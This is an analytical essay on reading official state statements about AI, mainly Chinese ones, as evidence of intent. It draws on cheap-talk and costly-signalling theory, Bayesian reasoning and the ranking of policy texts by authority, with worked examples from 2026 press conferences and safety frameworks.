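# Reading Official State Statements on AI as Evidence of Intent

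## What does it mean to read intent from a state's words on AI?

Governments discuss artificial intelligence in laws, plans, technical standards, speeches, summit declarations and answers to journalists. Foreign diplomats, intelligence analysts and researchers read these texts partly to predict what those governments will do. They want to know whether a government fears a disaster from AI, whether it would accept international limits, and how far its priorities are growth and order at home. Most of the debate is about China, whose leaders publish a lot but make decisions in private, though it is also difficult to infer intent from American texts.

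A short Chinese text shows the difficulty. After the Chinese foreign ministry's daily press conference on 15 September 2026, Bloomberg asked the ministry to explain its response, a day earlier, to American technology executives who had called for slower AI development. Bloomberg also asked how China assessed the risks of AI, including its possible use to produce biological weapons. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's answer appears at the end of the official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). Guo said that the speed of AI's progress made it all the more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", and that China puts "equal emphasis on development and security". According to *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua,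 he also said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone.

A reader who already thinks that Chinese leaders worry about catastrophe can point to the phrase "getting out of control" in Guo's reply. Someone who expects cooperation can point to the mention of the United Nations. Someone who thinks that industry comes first can point to the word "development" and take the remark about single countries and enterprises as a rebuff to the American firms. None of these readers has misread Guo, because a government with any of those priorities could have issued the whole reply. The reply is therefore weak evidence of which priorities the Chinese government holds.

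Guo did not mention biological weapons, although Bloomberg had asked about them directly. His full answer in Chinese, which the Beijing Daily printed in *中方如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (北京日报, 2026), does not mention them either. This omission is weak evidence about the government as a whole, because the ministry may have had no agreed wording on the subject and another Chinese body had already addressed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the second edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document from a national standards committee, warned that knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons could slip out of control.

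Which statement an analyst chooses affects the conclusion as much as how the analyst reads it. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that on 14 September the same spokesperson had said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. Quoting only that remark would suggest that the government dismisses safety warnings, while quoting only the next day's would suggest that it shares them. The contrast is a little weaker in context. Guo was answering a question about an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Beijing Hits Back At Anthropic CEO's Call To Curb China's AI Development* (2026) notes that the essay called for both a slowdown and continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so Guo may have been objecting to the restrictions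 more than to the warning.

### Statements, and what lies behind them

An official statement is a text or speech issued by a state, a ruling party or a body acting for them. Such statements range from laws with penalties to a spokesperson's reply, and much of what governments publish on AI falls in between. The third edition of the Chinese framework, which Guo cited in his reply, is guidance and binds nobody, as the interviewer pointed out in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a programme of the state broadcaster CCTV. The programme's guest, the law scholar Wen Yuheng, answered that regulators can still measure companies against it.

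Intent is what a government plans or is willing to do. Plans are easier to read because they often come with a date. Willingness is conditional. A government might accept a limit on its own laboratories if its rival accepted the same one, but outsiders can't observe this willingness until somebody makes the offer. Willingness also varies by issue. The same government could be ready to share reports of AI accidents but unwilling to cap the size of its models.

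Readers often slide from intent to three neighbouring things.

Belief is what a government takes to be true. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the standards committee TC260 wrote that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. This statement expresses a belief about AI but leaves open what the government will do. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable. Officials who hold that view can take the danger seriously without seeing any reason to slow down.

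Capability is what a government can do. US-led restrictions keep the most advanced AI chips from China. If Chinese developers train smaller models than American developers do, the shortage may explain it, and the smaller models would then be little evidence of what they would do with more chips. In The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, an analyst at the US National Defense University stressed that using a capability is a political choice, which depends on domestic conditions, perceived provocations and what other countries can do.

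A declared position is the stance a government takes in public. For example, PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that on 14 September President Trump compared worries about AI to a "global warming scam" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That same week, American and Chinese negotiators were due to meet in New York with AI on the agenda, and at their summit later in the month the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue with a channel for emergencies. Someone who had taken Trump's posts as a forecast would not have predicted this agreement.

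A better example of intent itself is the set of pledges Xi Jinping made in July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) lists, over five years, 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes for developing countries and access for 30 countries to an AI-powered weather-warning system. Outsiders will be able to count these. The day before, China's foreign minister had signed the agreement founding a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. This is good evidence that China plans to lead an international body and to spend money on it. The pledges don't show whether China would let such a body restrain it.

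### The competing hypotheses

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. One route to it is misuse, as when AI helps somebody make a weapon that kills huge numbers of people. Another is loss of control, when humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Chinese framework covers the possibility of an advanced system acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, called for vigilance over leading models that break out of their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and attack real systems.

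An official who talks about "loss of control" may mean anything from improper behaviour by an AI system to human extinction. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies listed "operational loss of control" in a policy on AI agents, the systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Their remedy was for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. At the other extreme, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

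With that said, outsiders mostly explain official statements on AI by one or more of five hypotheses about the government that issues them:

- Concern about catastrophic risk. Leaders think that harm on this scale is possible and would give up something they value to prevent it.
- Willingness to accept shared limits. The government would bind its own companies, laboratories or armed forces if others did the same.
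- Domestic stability. Officials regulate AI chiefly to keep society orderly. The second edition of the Chinese framework, as the Carnegie Endowment describes it, dwelt on how AI might unsettle employment, education, attitudes to having children and the traditional social order.
- Industrial advantage. The government wants the growth, and the lead over its rivals, that AI may bring. In a speech of August 2026 the Chinese Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI repeated the aim of a "smart economy and smart society" by 2035.
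- Diplomatic image. The government wants other countries to see it as responsible and its rival as selfish. After the American executives' appeal, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance and likened the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

The list also fits American texts. On 15 September, the day of Guo's reply, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee that "we are solving for both innovation and safety". At the same hearing he stressed the importance of keeping advanced chips from other countries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026). Bessent's wording is very close to Guo's "equal emphasis".

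All five hypotheses can be true of one government at once. A leadership can fear losing control of AI, hope for a treaty, censor chatbots, subsidise chip factories and enjoy the applause of developing countries, all without being insincere. Evidence for one hypothesis is therefore usually not evidence against another. Showing that Chinese officials want a strong AI industry, for example, does not show that their safety warnings are insincere. Outsiders need to know how much weight a government gives each aim when two of them conflict, and official texts tend not to make this clear. I doubt that anyone could extract a ranking from the opening principle of the new framework. In a single sentence, TC260 gave development and security equal weight, named the promotion of innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and made the prevention of risk the point from which everything starts and to which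 it returns.

When different aims favour the same action, even a government's conduct doesn't reveal which aim matters more to it. A government that cares only about sales and one that cares only about safety would both want AI agents that do not wreck their users' files. A government's priorities begin to show when it must accept a loss, such as a delayed product, a foreign inspector or a rival pulling ahead. Signalling theorists draw a related distinction between cheap talk, which a government can send or abandon without losing anything, and costly signals, which a government with other intentions would lose too much by imitating. China has started drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. If the final version holds back products that Chinese companies want to sell, it will be better evidence of concern about safety than speeches are.

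### A state is many bodies

So far "China" has meant a single author with a single intent, which is a simplification. In mid-September 2026, at least five Chinese bodies spoke about AI within days of one another. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. The standards committee published its framework under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator. The commerce ministry rejected American accusations that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from US models. The foreign ministry talked about the United Nations. The defence minister, Dong Jun, urged other countries to step up oversight of AI, but according to Bloomberg's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*, at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese armed forces have been trying to obtain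 advanced Nvidia chips.

Each government body's statements partly reflect its job. A security minister looks for threats, while a foreign ministry looks for partners. Budgets also influence what they say. The analyst in The Asan Forum argued that rivalry between the Chinese navy, air force and army explains why they have sought some weapons that outsiders might attribute to a national strategy. Dong's speech and the laboratories' search for chips could therefore mean that the military is insincere, that it wants both rules and chips, or that its speechwriters and hardware buyers hardly talk to each other. Washington's statements are also inconsistent. Trump mocked the warnings about AI one day before Bessent promised Congress both innovation and safety.

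Intentions also change after a text is published. On 28 September, after the summit, a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China was adjusting its position, since the new dialogue with the United States looked closer to the American approach than to China's. The China Review News Agency's *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通* reports that Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel, then said China was also willing to hold a government-to-government AI dialogue with Washington. The bargaining may have changed Beijing's position, or Beijing may have been open to both routes all along and only then had a reason to mention the second. The problem is worse over longer periods. The Asan Forum essay gives the example that a reader in 1975 trying to predict China's goals for 1985 would almost certainly have failed, because Deng Xiaoping changed the country's course in 1978.

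### What depends on the answer

Other governments have to decide whether to negotiate with China over AI, restrict its access to the technology or race it, and each choice depends on a guess about China's intent. If Chinese leaders do give great weight to catastrophic risk, American negotiators have something to trade, and a government that dismisses the Chinese texts as public relations loses a deal and speeds up a race that both sides fear. If image and industry matter more to Chinese leaders than anything else, a United States that slows its own laboratories in the hope of a matching step gives up its lead and gets nothing in return. Chinese officials have to make the same kind of guess about American intent. Amodei wanted cooperation on safety alongside chip restrictions, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ETV Bharat, asked what cooperation on those terms would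 even look like from Beijing's side.

Some scholars think outsiders can never judge a state's intentions well. Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, and concluded that competition will remain the norm. Four other scholars disputed his argument in the same journal, in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2016). The Asan Forum essay takes the middle position that only someone inside the leadership could be highly confident, but that outsiders can draw tentative conclusions by checking what a state says against what it builds and does.

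How much Rosato's doubt matters depends on the decision being made. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), said Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement and that it would be enough for them to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. An emergency telephone line would require about as much trust as that acknowledgment. A mutual halt to training new models would require far more, since either side could lose a great deal if the other had never meant to stop.

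## When can a government's words tell others what it intends?

Offering an emergency telephone line or a mutual halt to AI training requires nothing of a government beyond words, but the two offers differ in how much the government would gain if others wrongly believed it. It would gain nothing by offering a line it never meant to use, but it could take the lead by promising a halt and cheating. A model from economics shows how much information statements can convey as the temptation to mislead grows.

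### What costless words can carry

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver does not. The sender picks a message, the receiver reads it and acts, and the action affects both. The message itself does not affect either side's payoff, and the receiver cannot check whether it is true. In the case of AI, the sender is a state, the receiver is a foreign analyst, and only the state knows how concerned it is about catastrophic risk. Call that concern θ, a number from 0 (no concern) to 1 (it would give up almost anything to reduce the risk). Before reading the message, the analyst considers every value of θ equally likely.

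The analyst wants the estimate, a, to be as close to θ as possible. The state wants it to be θ + b, where b is the state's bias. A government that wants to look more responsible than it is has a positive b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the value it wants, so the analyst loses (θ − a)² and the state loses (θ + b − a)².

A state that benefits from overstating its concern will not report it exactly. Suppose b is 0.05 and analysts take announcements at face value. A state with a true concern of 0.30 will then announce 0.35. If analysts expect this and subtract 0.05, the state will announce 0.40, and each further correction will lead it to exaggerate more.

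Vague messages can remain credible because a state with only a few phrases to choose from can't exaggerate slightly. It has to jump to the next phrase, which may make it look more worried than it wants to. In effect, the state reports only the range in which its θ falls. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model has this form, where an equilibrium is a pattern of speaking and reading that neither side would gain by abandoning alone.

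Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the condition that fixes the boundaries between the ranges. An analyst who hears the phrase for a range guesses its midpoint. A state that sits exactly on the boundary θₙ must be indifferent between the phrase below and the phrase above, or else states close to the boundary would switch. The belief it wants to create, θₙ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

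θₙ + b = ½ × [(θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2]

which rearranges to

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be greater than zero, N messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, three messages give 0.6 on the left-hand side and pass the test, while four give 1.2 and fail. The lowest range is (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13 wide, and the other two are 0.33 and 0.53 wide, so the cut-offs are at about 0.13 and 0.47. The three messages might be "we are following the matter", "we are concerned" and "we are gravely concerned", from which the analyst would estimate θ at 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73 respectively. A state with a true concern of 0.40 would like analysts to believe 0.45. "Concerned" would lead them to believe 0.30, which is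 0.15 too low, and "gravely concerned" would lead them to believe 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. The state therefore says "concerned", which is accurate because 0.40 falls in the middle range.

The table below works out the same condition for other biases. The typical error is the square root of the analyst's average squared miss.

| Bias b | Messages possible | Cut-offs | Analyst's typical error |
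|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The state can send two distinct messages only if 2 × 2 × 1 × b is less than 1. At b = 0.25, where the state's wish to look worried amounts to a quarter of the whole scale, the product is exactly 1. At this value of b or higher, the state can't convey even the difference between high and low concern, and the analyst does as well by ignoring its statements.

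The widest range is always at the end of the scale towards which the state wants to push its readers. With b = 0.05, "gravely concerned" covers more than half of the scale, while "following the matter" covers about an eighth. If a government wants to look responsible, outsiders therefore learn more from an admission that it puts growth first than from a warning about catastrophe. If it wants to look relaxed, perhaps to please investors, b is negative and outsiders learn more from the warning. An analyst needs a view about the direction of the bias before reading the text, and analysts of Chinese statements disagree about that direction.

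These figures are also upper limits. Wolitzky notes that a "babbling" equilibrium always exists, in which the sender's words have no connection to the truth and the receiver rightly ignores them. Even two governments with similar interests can fall into this pattern. When one side's gain is the other's loss, babbling is the only equilibrium.

Statements can be more informative when they compare two subjects. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods of unknown quality and a buyer will take one at most. The buyer would learn nothing from the seller's praise for either good alone. But if the seller says only which good is better, the buyer can believe it, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a government might be believable about which AI danger worries it more, say biological weapons or loss of control, even when nobody trusts its statements about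 how worried it is. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, found something similar for states in a crisis, where costless messages can change beliefs dramatically once two issues are in dispute. Wolitzky questions how robust the seller example is, though. It works because the seller doesn't care which good the buyer takes, and even a slight preference could lead the seller to name the favored good rather than the better one. A government with a large biotechnology industry might likewise prefer to name one danger over the other.

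### Signals, indices and four kinds of cost

States also act, and some acts are harder to fake than words. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal, such as a diplomatic protest or a speech on AI safety, gets its meaning from convention, and a dishonest state can send it as easily as an honest one. An index, such as the number of advanced chips a state's laboratories use, is evidence that observers believe is closely tied to the state's characteristics or plans. According to Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), analysts can believe sources that a state cannot manipulate, but they can learn from sources it can manipulate only in certain contexts. An index may become unreliable once a government learns that outsiders are watching it.

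A signal is more believable if a state sacrifices or risks something to send it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways of doing this. Leaders sink costs when they spend something at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they commit themselves publicly, so that domestic audiences will punish them if they back down. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged the puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in all real cases.

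Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two methods differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later. Two other combinations are therefore possible. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. Reducible costs are incurred at the outset, but the state recovers some of them if it keeps its word. Bomb shelters are an example, because they make a war less costly for a country that does fight one. Quek used reducible costs to explain President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961. Jervis had observed that these moves were inexpensive and did little for the American military position, yet surprised the Soviet leader. Shelters and civil defence made sense chiefly for a government prepared to fight.

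Quek then tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry it out. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. The dip at 2 could be chance, but the low cost clearly didn't help, and the same was true of tied hands and instalments. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95. Words alone also had some effect, since 54 per cent of the people who read about a zero-cost threat in the sunk-cost experiment found it credible.

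These ratings measure what persuades people, which may differ from what should persuade them, and participants were judging imaginary countries. If foreign officials react similarly, a government that sets up a small AI safety office to prove its sincerity will probably not convince anyone who doesn't already believe it.

### Costly signals in AI policy

*Decoding Intentions* (2023) was the first sustained attempt to apply these categories to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote the brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The last column of the table gives some of their examples.

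| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does the bill depend on later conduct? | Security example | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays if it breaks its word | Public threat before voters | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Mobilising troops | Licensing rules for algorithms, large test facilities |
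| Instalment | Later | No | Upkeep of a foreign base | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers some if it keeps its word | Bomb shelters | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Some of the AI examples are weaker than their place in the table suggests. A policy statement ties a government's hands only if somebody can tell when the government has broken it and can punish it for doing so. This doesn't require elections, since Quek cites several studies that find audience costs under authoritarian governments too. But a sentence about preventing AI from "getting out of control", like the one Guo Jiakun gave Bloomberg, promises no particular conduct, so no audience could catch the Chinese government breaking it. An audience could check a promise to test every model above a certain size before release.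 Investment in interpretable models has a different weakness. A government that cared only about its industry might also fund the research, because companies can sell systems that customers understand.

One of CSET's three case studies covers major powers' signals about military AI and autonomous weapons. Another covers the American government's promotion of "democratic AI", meaning systems designed with human rights, civil liberties, data protection and privacy in mind. This campaign could alienate partners who do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy, which Washington may not have intended. The risk of alienating those partners shows that the government valued something above an easy relationship with them, though that might equally have been the contrast with China.

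The remaining case study looks at how private companies release large language models. Companies lead much of AI development and their motives can differ from their government's, so a foreign reader may not know whose intention a release reveals. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that signals can be powerful when public and private messages go together, and that some signals are unintentional. In an example from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Google unintentionally sent Beijing a signal about the United States. The paper quotes research which found that Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

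### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Most of this theory was developed to explain threats, in which a state tries to prove that it will fight. In official statements on AI, states mostly try to prove that they are responsible, peaceful or willing to cooperate. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argued that this is systematically harder than making a threat credible. He first corrected a common reading of "costly" signals, explaining that a credible signal need not burden an honest sender at all, as long as it would heavily burden a dishonest one. The ideal case is admitting inspectors, which is easy for a country with nothing to hide but ruinous for one that is cheating.

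Yoder found that, in practice, the main signals of reassurance leave even honest states vulnerable. A country that let foreigners inspect its AI data centres might prove its good faith but also reveal military secrets. Honest governments therefore hesitate to send such signals, and others cannot tell them apart from dishonest governments that also hesitate.

A rising state's good behaviour while it is weak is also hard to interpret, because it may only reflect pressure that will ease as the state grows. A letter in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) argues that Beijing's tolerance for risk has increased along with its capabilities, even if its goals have stayed the same. Yoder's last obstacle is that a reader often can't tell which issue motivated an act. A strict licensing rule for chatbots may show that a government fears loss of control,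 or only that it wants to decide what citizens read about politics.

Patell and Guest imagined that the United States was about to build AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of rival states, and asked how it could persuade those rivals in advance that it would hold back. Sunk costs would fail. A restrained America and an aggressive one would both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one would gain more by avoiding it, since it could dominate everyone afterwards. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would. Instalment costs would fail for the same reason. Tied hands would work only if the penalty for breaking the promise were larger than the gain from domination, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

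Patell and Guest considered reducible costs more promising. For instance, the United States could place assets in escrow and recover them only if it kept its commitment. But the assets might be worth too little compared with what the country could gain by breaking its commitment, and governments have little experience with such arrangements. Even a sincere promise could lapse if new leaders took over or the same leaders came to like having so much power.

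All this describes the hardest case. Patell and Guest noted that rivals may doubt that AI could give anybody such dominance, that the United States would be the one to gain it, or that the United States would use it against them. A rival with these doubts need only be reassured that the danger is small enough to make attacking a mistake. Ordinary diplomacy can help, and Patell and Guest called the evidence it provides "noisy" but "not valueless". Regular meetings also show whether new leaders still hold the old position.

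### Putting a number on a statement

Noisy evidence is easier to handle with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of new information. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't change how likely the hypothesis is.

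In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a government would delay a profitable AI product to reduce catastrophic risk. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The government then issues a statement about keeping AI under human control. The analyst estimates that a government with this intention would issue such a statement 90 per cent of the time, and that one without it would do so 75 per cent of the time because it would help its image. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.8, which is a probability of 44 per cent.

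Suppose the government had actually held up a product at real cost to its companies. If the analyst thinks that 50 per cent of governments with the intention would do this, but only 10 per cent of those without it, the ratio is 5. The odds then rise from 0.67 to 3.33, and the probability rises to 77 per cent.

The figure of 1.2 is a guess, but the Crawford and Sobel model gives some idea of when it is reasonable. If the hypothesis is that θ is above 0.5 and the state's bias is 0.20, its stronger phrase covers every θ from 0.10 up. States with θ above 0.5 always use that phrase and states with θ below 0.5 use it 80 per cent of the time, so the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1.25. With a bias of 0.05, the strongest phrase has a ratio of 15, which makes it much better evidence than the delayed product. A statement from a government with little reason to exaggerate can therefore be stronger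 evidence than an expensive act by one with mixed motives.

Analysts can go most wrong by treating repeated statements as independent evidence. If spokespeople use the same phrase at ten press conferences and the analyst multiplies by 1.2 each time, the combined ratio reaches 6.2 and the probability rises to about 80 per cent. The ten press conferences would then count for more than the delayed product. But once a ministry has approved a phrase, its spokespeople will keep using it whatever the government intends, so the second to tenth uses have ratios close to 1 and the probability should stay near 44 per cent. A similar statement from a body that doesn't take its wording from the ministry would deserve more weight.

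Inaction is also evidence of intent. If half of the governments with the intention would have delayed the product, but only a tenth of those without it would have, then a failure to delay has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and the probability that the government has the intention falls from 40 to 27 per cent. This applies only if the government has had an occasion to act, which it has not if its country's companies have yet to build a dangerous product.

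The starting estimate still matters a great deal. After the same costly act, an analyst who began at 10 per cent should move to 36 per cent, and one who began at 80 per cent should move to 95. Both should at least move in the same direction, but people often don't. *Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) found this in two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. Writing down the ratio before looking at the evidence gives some protection against this, because a sceptic then has to say in advance what would count as evidence.

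### Can outsiders know a great power's intentions at all?

Rosato would consider most of this study of official statements futile when the subject is a great power's plans for using force. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), he argues that intentions are private information. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for dealing with a major rival, and they can lie about them, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

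He argued that a country's domestic character doesn't reveal its intentions, because similar states fight one another. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Behaviour is not much better evidence. Great powers seldom disarm enough to prove anything, and delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive. Membership of an international institution also proves little, since nobody can force a powerful state to obey the rules. Even a correct reading of a state's intentions goes out of date, because leaders and circumstances change.

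Charles Glaser argued in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) that a state which only wants security can show this by accepting limits on its offensive weapons that a greedy state would refuse. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argues that such a gesture also has to be the right size. It should be small enough for a trustworthy state to survive if the other side takes advantage of it, and large enough to deter a hostile state that is only pretending to be trustworthy. Neither argument requires certainty, because a state can make its rival somewhat less afraid, watch the response, and then try something larger.

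Robert Trager went further in challenging the sceptics, arguing that states can learn from private statements even when no public commitment or military move backs them. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria was against German interests. Germany said this only in private and had moved no troops, but from then on Russia expected it to support Austria. According to a Russian diplomat, Russia decided against declaring war for that reason.

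Trager's explanation is that Germany's answer was risky, because Russia might have concluded that Germany was hostile and turned against it on other matters. If Germany had cared little about Austria, it would not have taken that risk. He compared Germany to an applicant for a pilot's job, who has good reason not to invent flying experience because the employer might believe the story and put the applicant in the cockpit. Trager still classed such messages as costless. A message that costs $100 to send is a costly signal, while one that is free to send but leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender is costless, though a liar has the same reason to avoid either.

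In the same model, a determined state sometimes keeps quiet about its determination, because a warning would give its opponent time to prepare. A government set on winning an AI race might keep quiet for the same reason, so a lack of threatening statements is poor evidence of peaceful plans.

Trager later tested his ideas on British diplomatic documents from 1855 to 1914 in his book *Diplomacy* (2017). Four scholars reviewed it in *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020). All four admired the book, but some of their reservations matter here. Marcus Holmes pointed out that most of the intentions it covers concern the next few days, weeks or months, and that being firm is different from planning to fight. He also thought that the cost of a signal depends partly on who is judging it. When the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat visited Israel in 1977, at great cost to himself, the Israeli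 prime minister still doubted that he wanted peace. Todd Hall observed that the European diplomats of the period had rules and expectations in common that others may not share.

Rosato is right about the long run. Nobody can say with confidence what either the Chinese or the American government would do ten years from now with a decisive lead in AI, and Patell and Guest's analysis suggests that most promises about it would deserve little trust. But it doesn't follow from outsiders' lack of confidence that competition is inevitable, as Rosato concludes. Each of his examples shows that a type of evidence has misled people, so its likelihood ratio is modest. The evidence would be worthless only if the ratio were 1, which his historical cases don't show. Several modest, independent pieces of evidence can raise an analyst's confidence from 40 per cent to 80, which is enough for many decisions,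 such as whether to exchange reports on AI accidents, though not for a mutual halt to training.

Glaser and Kydd's position therefore holds up best, qualified by Yoder's warning that reassuring signals are scarcer than the early models assumed. Trager's position holds only for messages that could provoke a reaction the sender would regret. Most public statements on AI don't qualify, because officials write them to please several audiences and offend none. The private sessions of the new dialogue between Washington and Beijing could be more revealing, since either side might say something there that puts other parts of the relationship at risk. But outsiders will mostly see only the readouts, the accounts that the two governments choose to publish.

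## Who is speaking, with what authority, and to whom?

Outsiders who have only published texts need to know how much of the government stands behind each one. Journalists often misjudge this. After President-elect Donald Trump spoke by phone with Taiwan's president in 2016, a Guardian headline cited Chinese "state media" as saying that China should plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in the Global Times, a mass-market paper that belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. According to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), the Global Times is a commercial venture and does not speak even for People's Daily.

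A text's authority is how far it commits the leadership, judged by who issued it and in what form. Authority differs from legal force. A speech by Xi Jinping has great authority, and officials will use it as a guide, but no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. A ministry's rules for chatbots can lead to fines, but outsiders may learn little from them about what the leadership wants beyond chatbots.

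### The Chinese order

The table combines two rankings. Ng's talk *AI Policy in China*, for the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, sorts policies from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) ranks leaders, ministries and newspapers.

| Text | Example on AI | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | The third plenum's call in 2024 for AI safety oversight | All party and state bodies must work towards it, by means it leaves open |
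| Leader's speech | Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | Officials follow its line, and ministries work out the details |
| Law | The Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025 to cover AI | Companies and agencies, with penalties |
| State Council opinions | The "AI Plus" plan of 2025 | Ministries and provinces must carry it out, while companies feel it indirectly |
| Ministry measures | Rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI | Companies offering those services |
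| Technical standard | Standards for watermarks and safety self-assessment | Mostly voluntary, unless a regulator requires it |
| Expert framework | The AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody directly |
| Spokesperson's reply | Guo Jiakun's answer to Bloomberg | The ministry's public position for now |
| State media | People's Daily, Global Times | A People's Daily editorial speaks for the Central Committee, a signed article for its author |
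| Think tanks and scientists | Essays, interviews, open letters | The author |

The order of authority is rough, but a People's Daily editorial outranks a spokesperson's reply. The texts that accompany a high-level decision can be more informative than the decision itself. The third plenum's resolution only proposed oversight systems to keep AI safe, but the official study materials, which Xi and other top leaders co-edited, tell officials to prevent AI risks in advance and class AI safety with biological security and natural disasters. Ng called this one of the strongest public signals that China's top leaders are concerned.

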